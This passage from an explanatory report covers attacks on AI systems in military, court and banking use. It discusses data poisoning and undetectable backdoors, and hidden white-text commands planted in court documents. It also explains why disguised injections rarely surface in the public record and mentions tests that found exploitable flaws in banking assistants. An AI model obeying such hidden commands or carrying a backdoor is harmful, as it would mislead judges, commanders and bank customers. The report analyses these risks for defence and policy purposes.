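RAND finds that even the belief that a system is vulnerable weakens the credibility of UK defence in the eyes of adversaries and allies. An enemy could therefore benefit from falsely claiming to have poisoned a country's data. The claim would be hard to disprove, since a scan that finds no backdoor can't rule out every kind. RAND also concludes that attacks on AI systems may favour the side that strikes first or takes the offensive. European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* offers a possible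 reason, which is that an attack often takes less expertise and money than building the system, and making AI more resilient often reduces its performance.

Commanders don't always have to settle the cause before they act. A 9% chance of an attack is enough reason to stop relying on a system, save its logs and check its claim against a source that it didn't use. Unlike retaliation, those steps make sense whether the cause was an error or an attack, and they are easy to reverse. RAND's recommendations include fallback options for when a system fails, communication channels with adversaries, and clear red lines. Fallback options matter most in the first hours, because commanders with no other way to track ships will be tempted to keep trusting the suspect system.

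RAND's scenarios help governments think through these consequences but don't show how likely any of them is. The cargo ship incident shows that an AI error can bring two nuclear powers close to a confrontation, but not that an enemy could cause such an error on purpose or choose when it happens.

### Why there are so few public cases

The court cases described here all involved hidden commands, and in Connecticut and Parauapebas the commands changed nothing. These cases don't show that attacks on courts fail. Hidden text is easy to identify once somebody looks for it, but a false statement in a visible document might pass for an honest mistake. The attacks that work best are the least likely to appear in a judgment, because the victims don't know about them.

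Differences in how often attempts are discovered can greatly distort the public record. Suppose that courts discover half of all attempts that use white text but only 1 in 100 well-disguised ones. Five discovered cases of white text would suggest about ten attempts. But if there had also been 100 well-disguised attempts, there would be a 37% chance that courts had discovered none.

More cases are known from courts than from banks or armed forces, but this may reflect differences in disclosure rather than in how often each is attacked. Judges publish their decisions and sometimes want to deter others, while banks have reason to fix flaws quietly and armed forces classify their failures. DARPA states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, but attempts may have failed, remained secret or gone unnoticed.

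The lack of cases is evidence against criminals regularly emptying accounts through banking assistants, because customers would complain and the losses would be hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence against a few altered loan decisions or a slanted intelligence summary, which would look like ordinary errors. The bunq and Vincent tests show that products in use had exploitable flaws, but not that any criminal found them first.

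RAND recommends that governments share information about incidents with their allies and review serious ones to identify the cause. Such reviews would help only if they also covered failures that looked like ordinary errors. Otherwise they would miss attacks that nobody had recognised.
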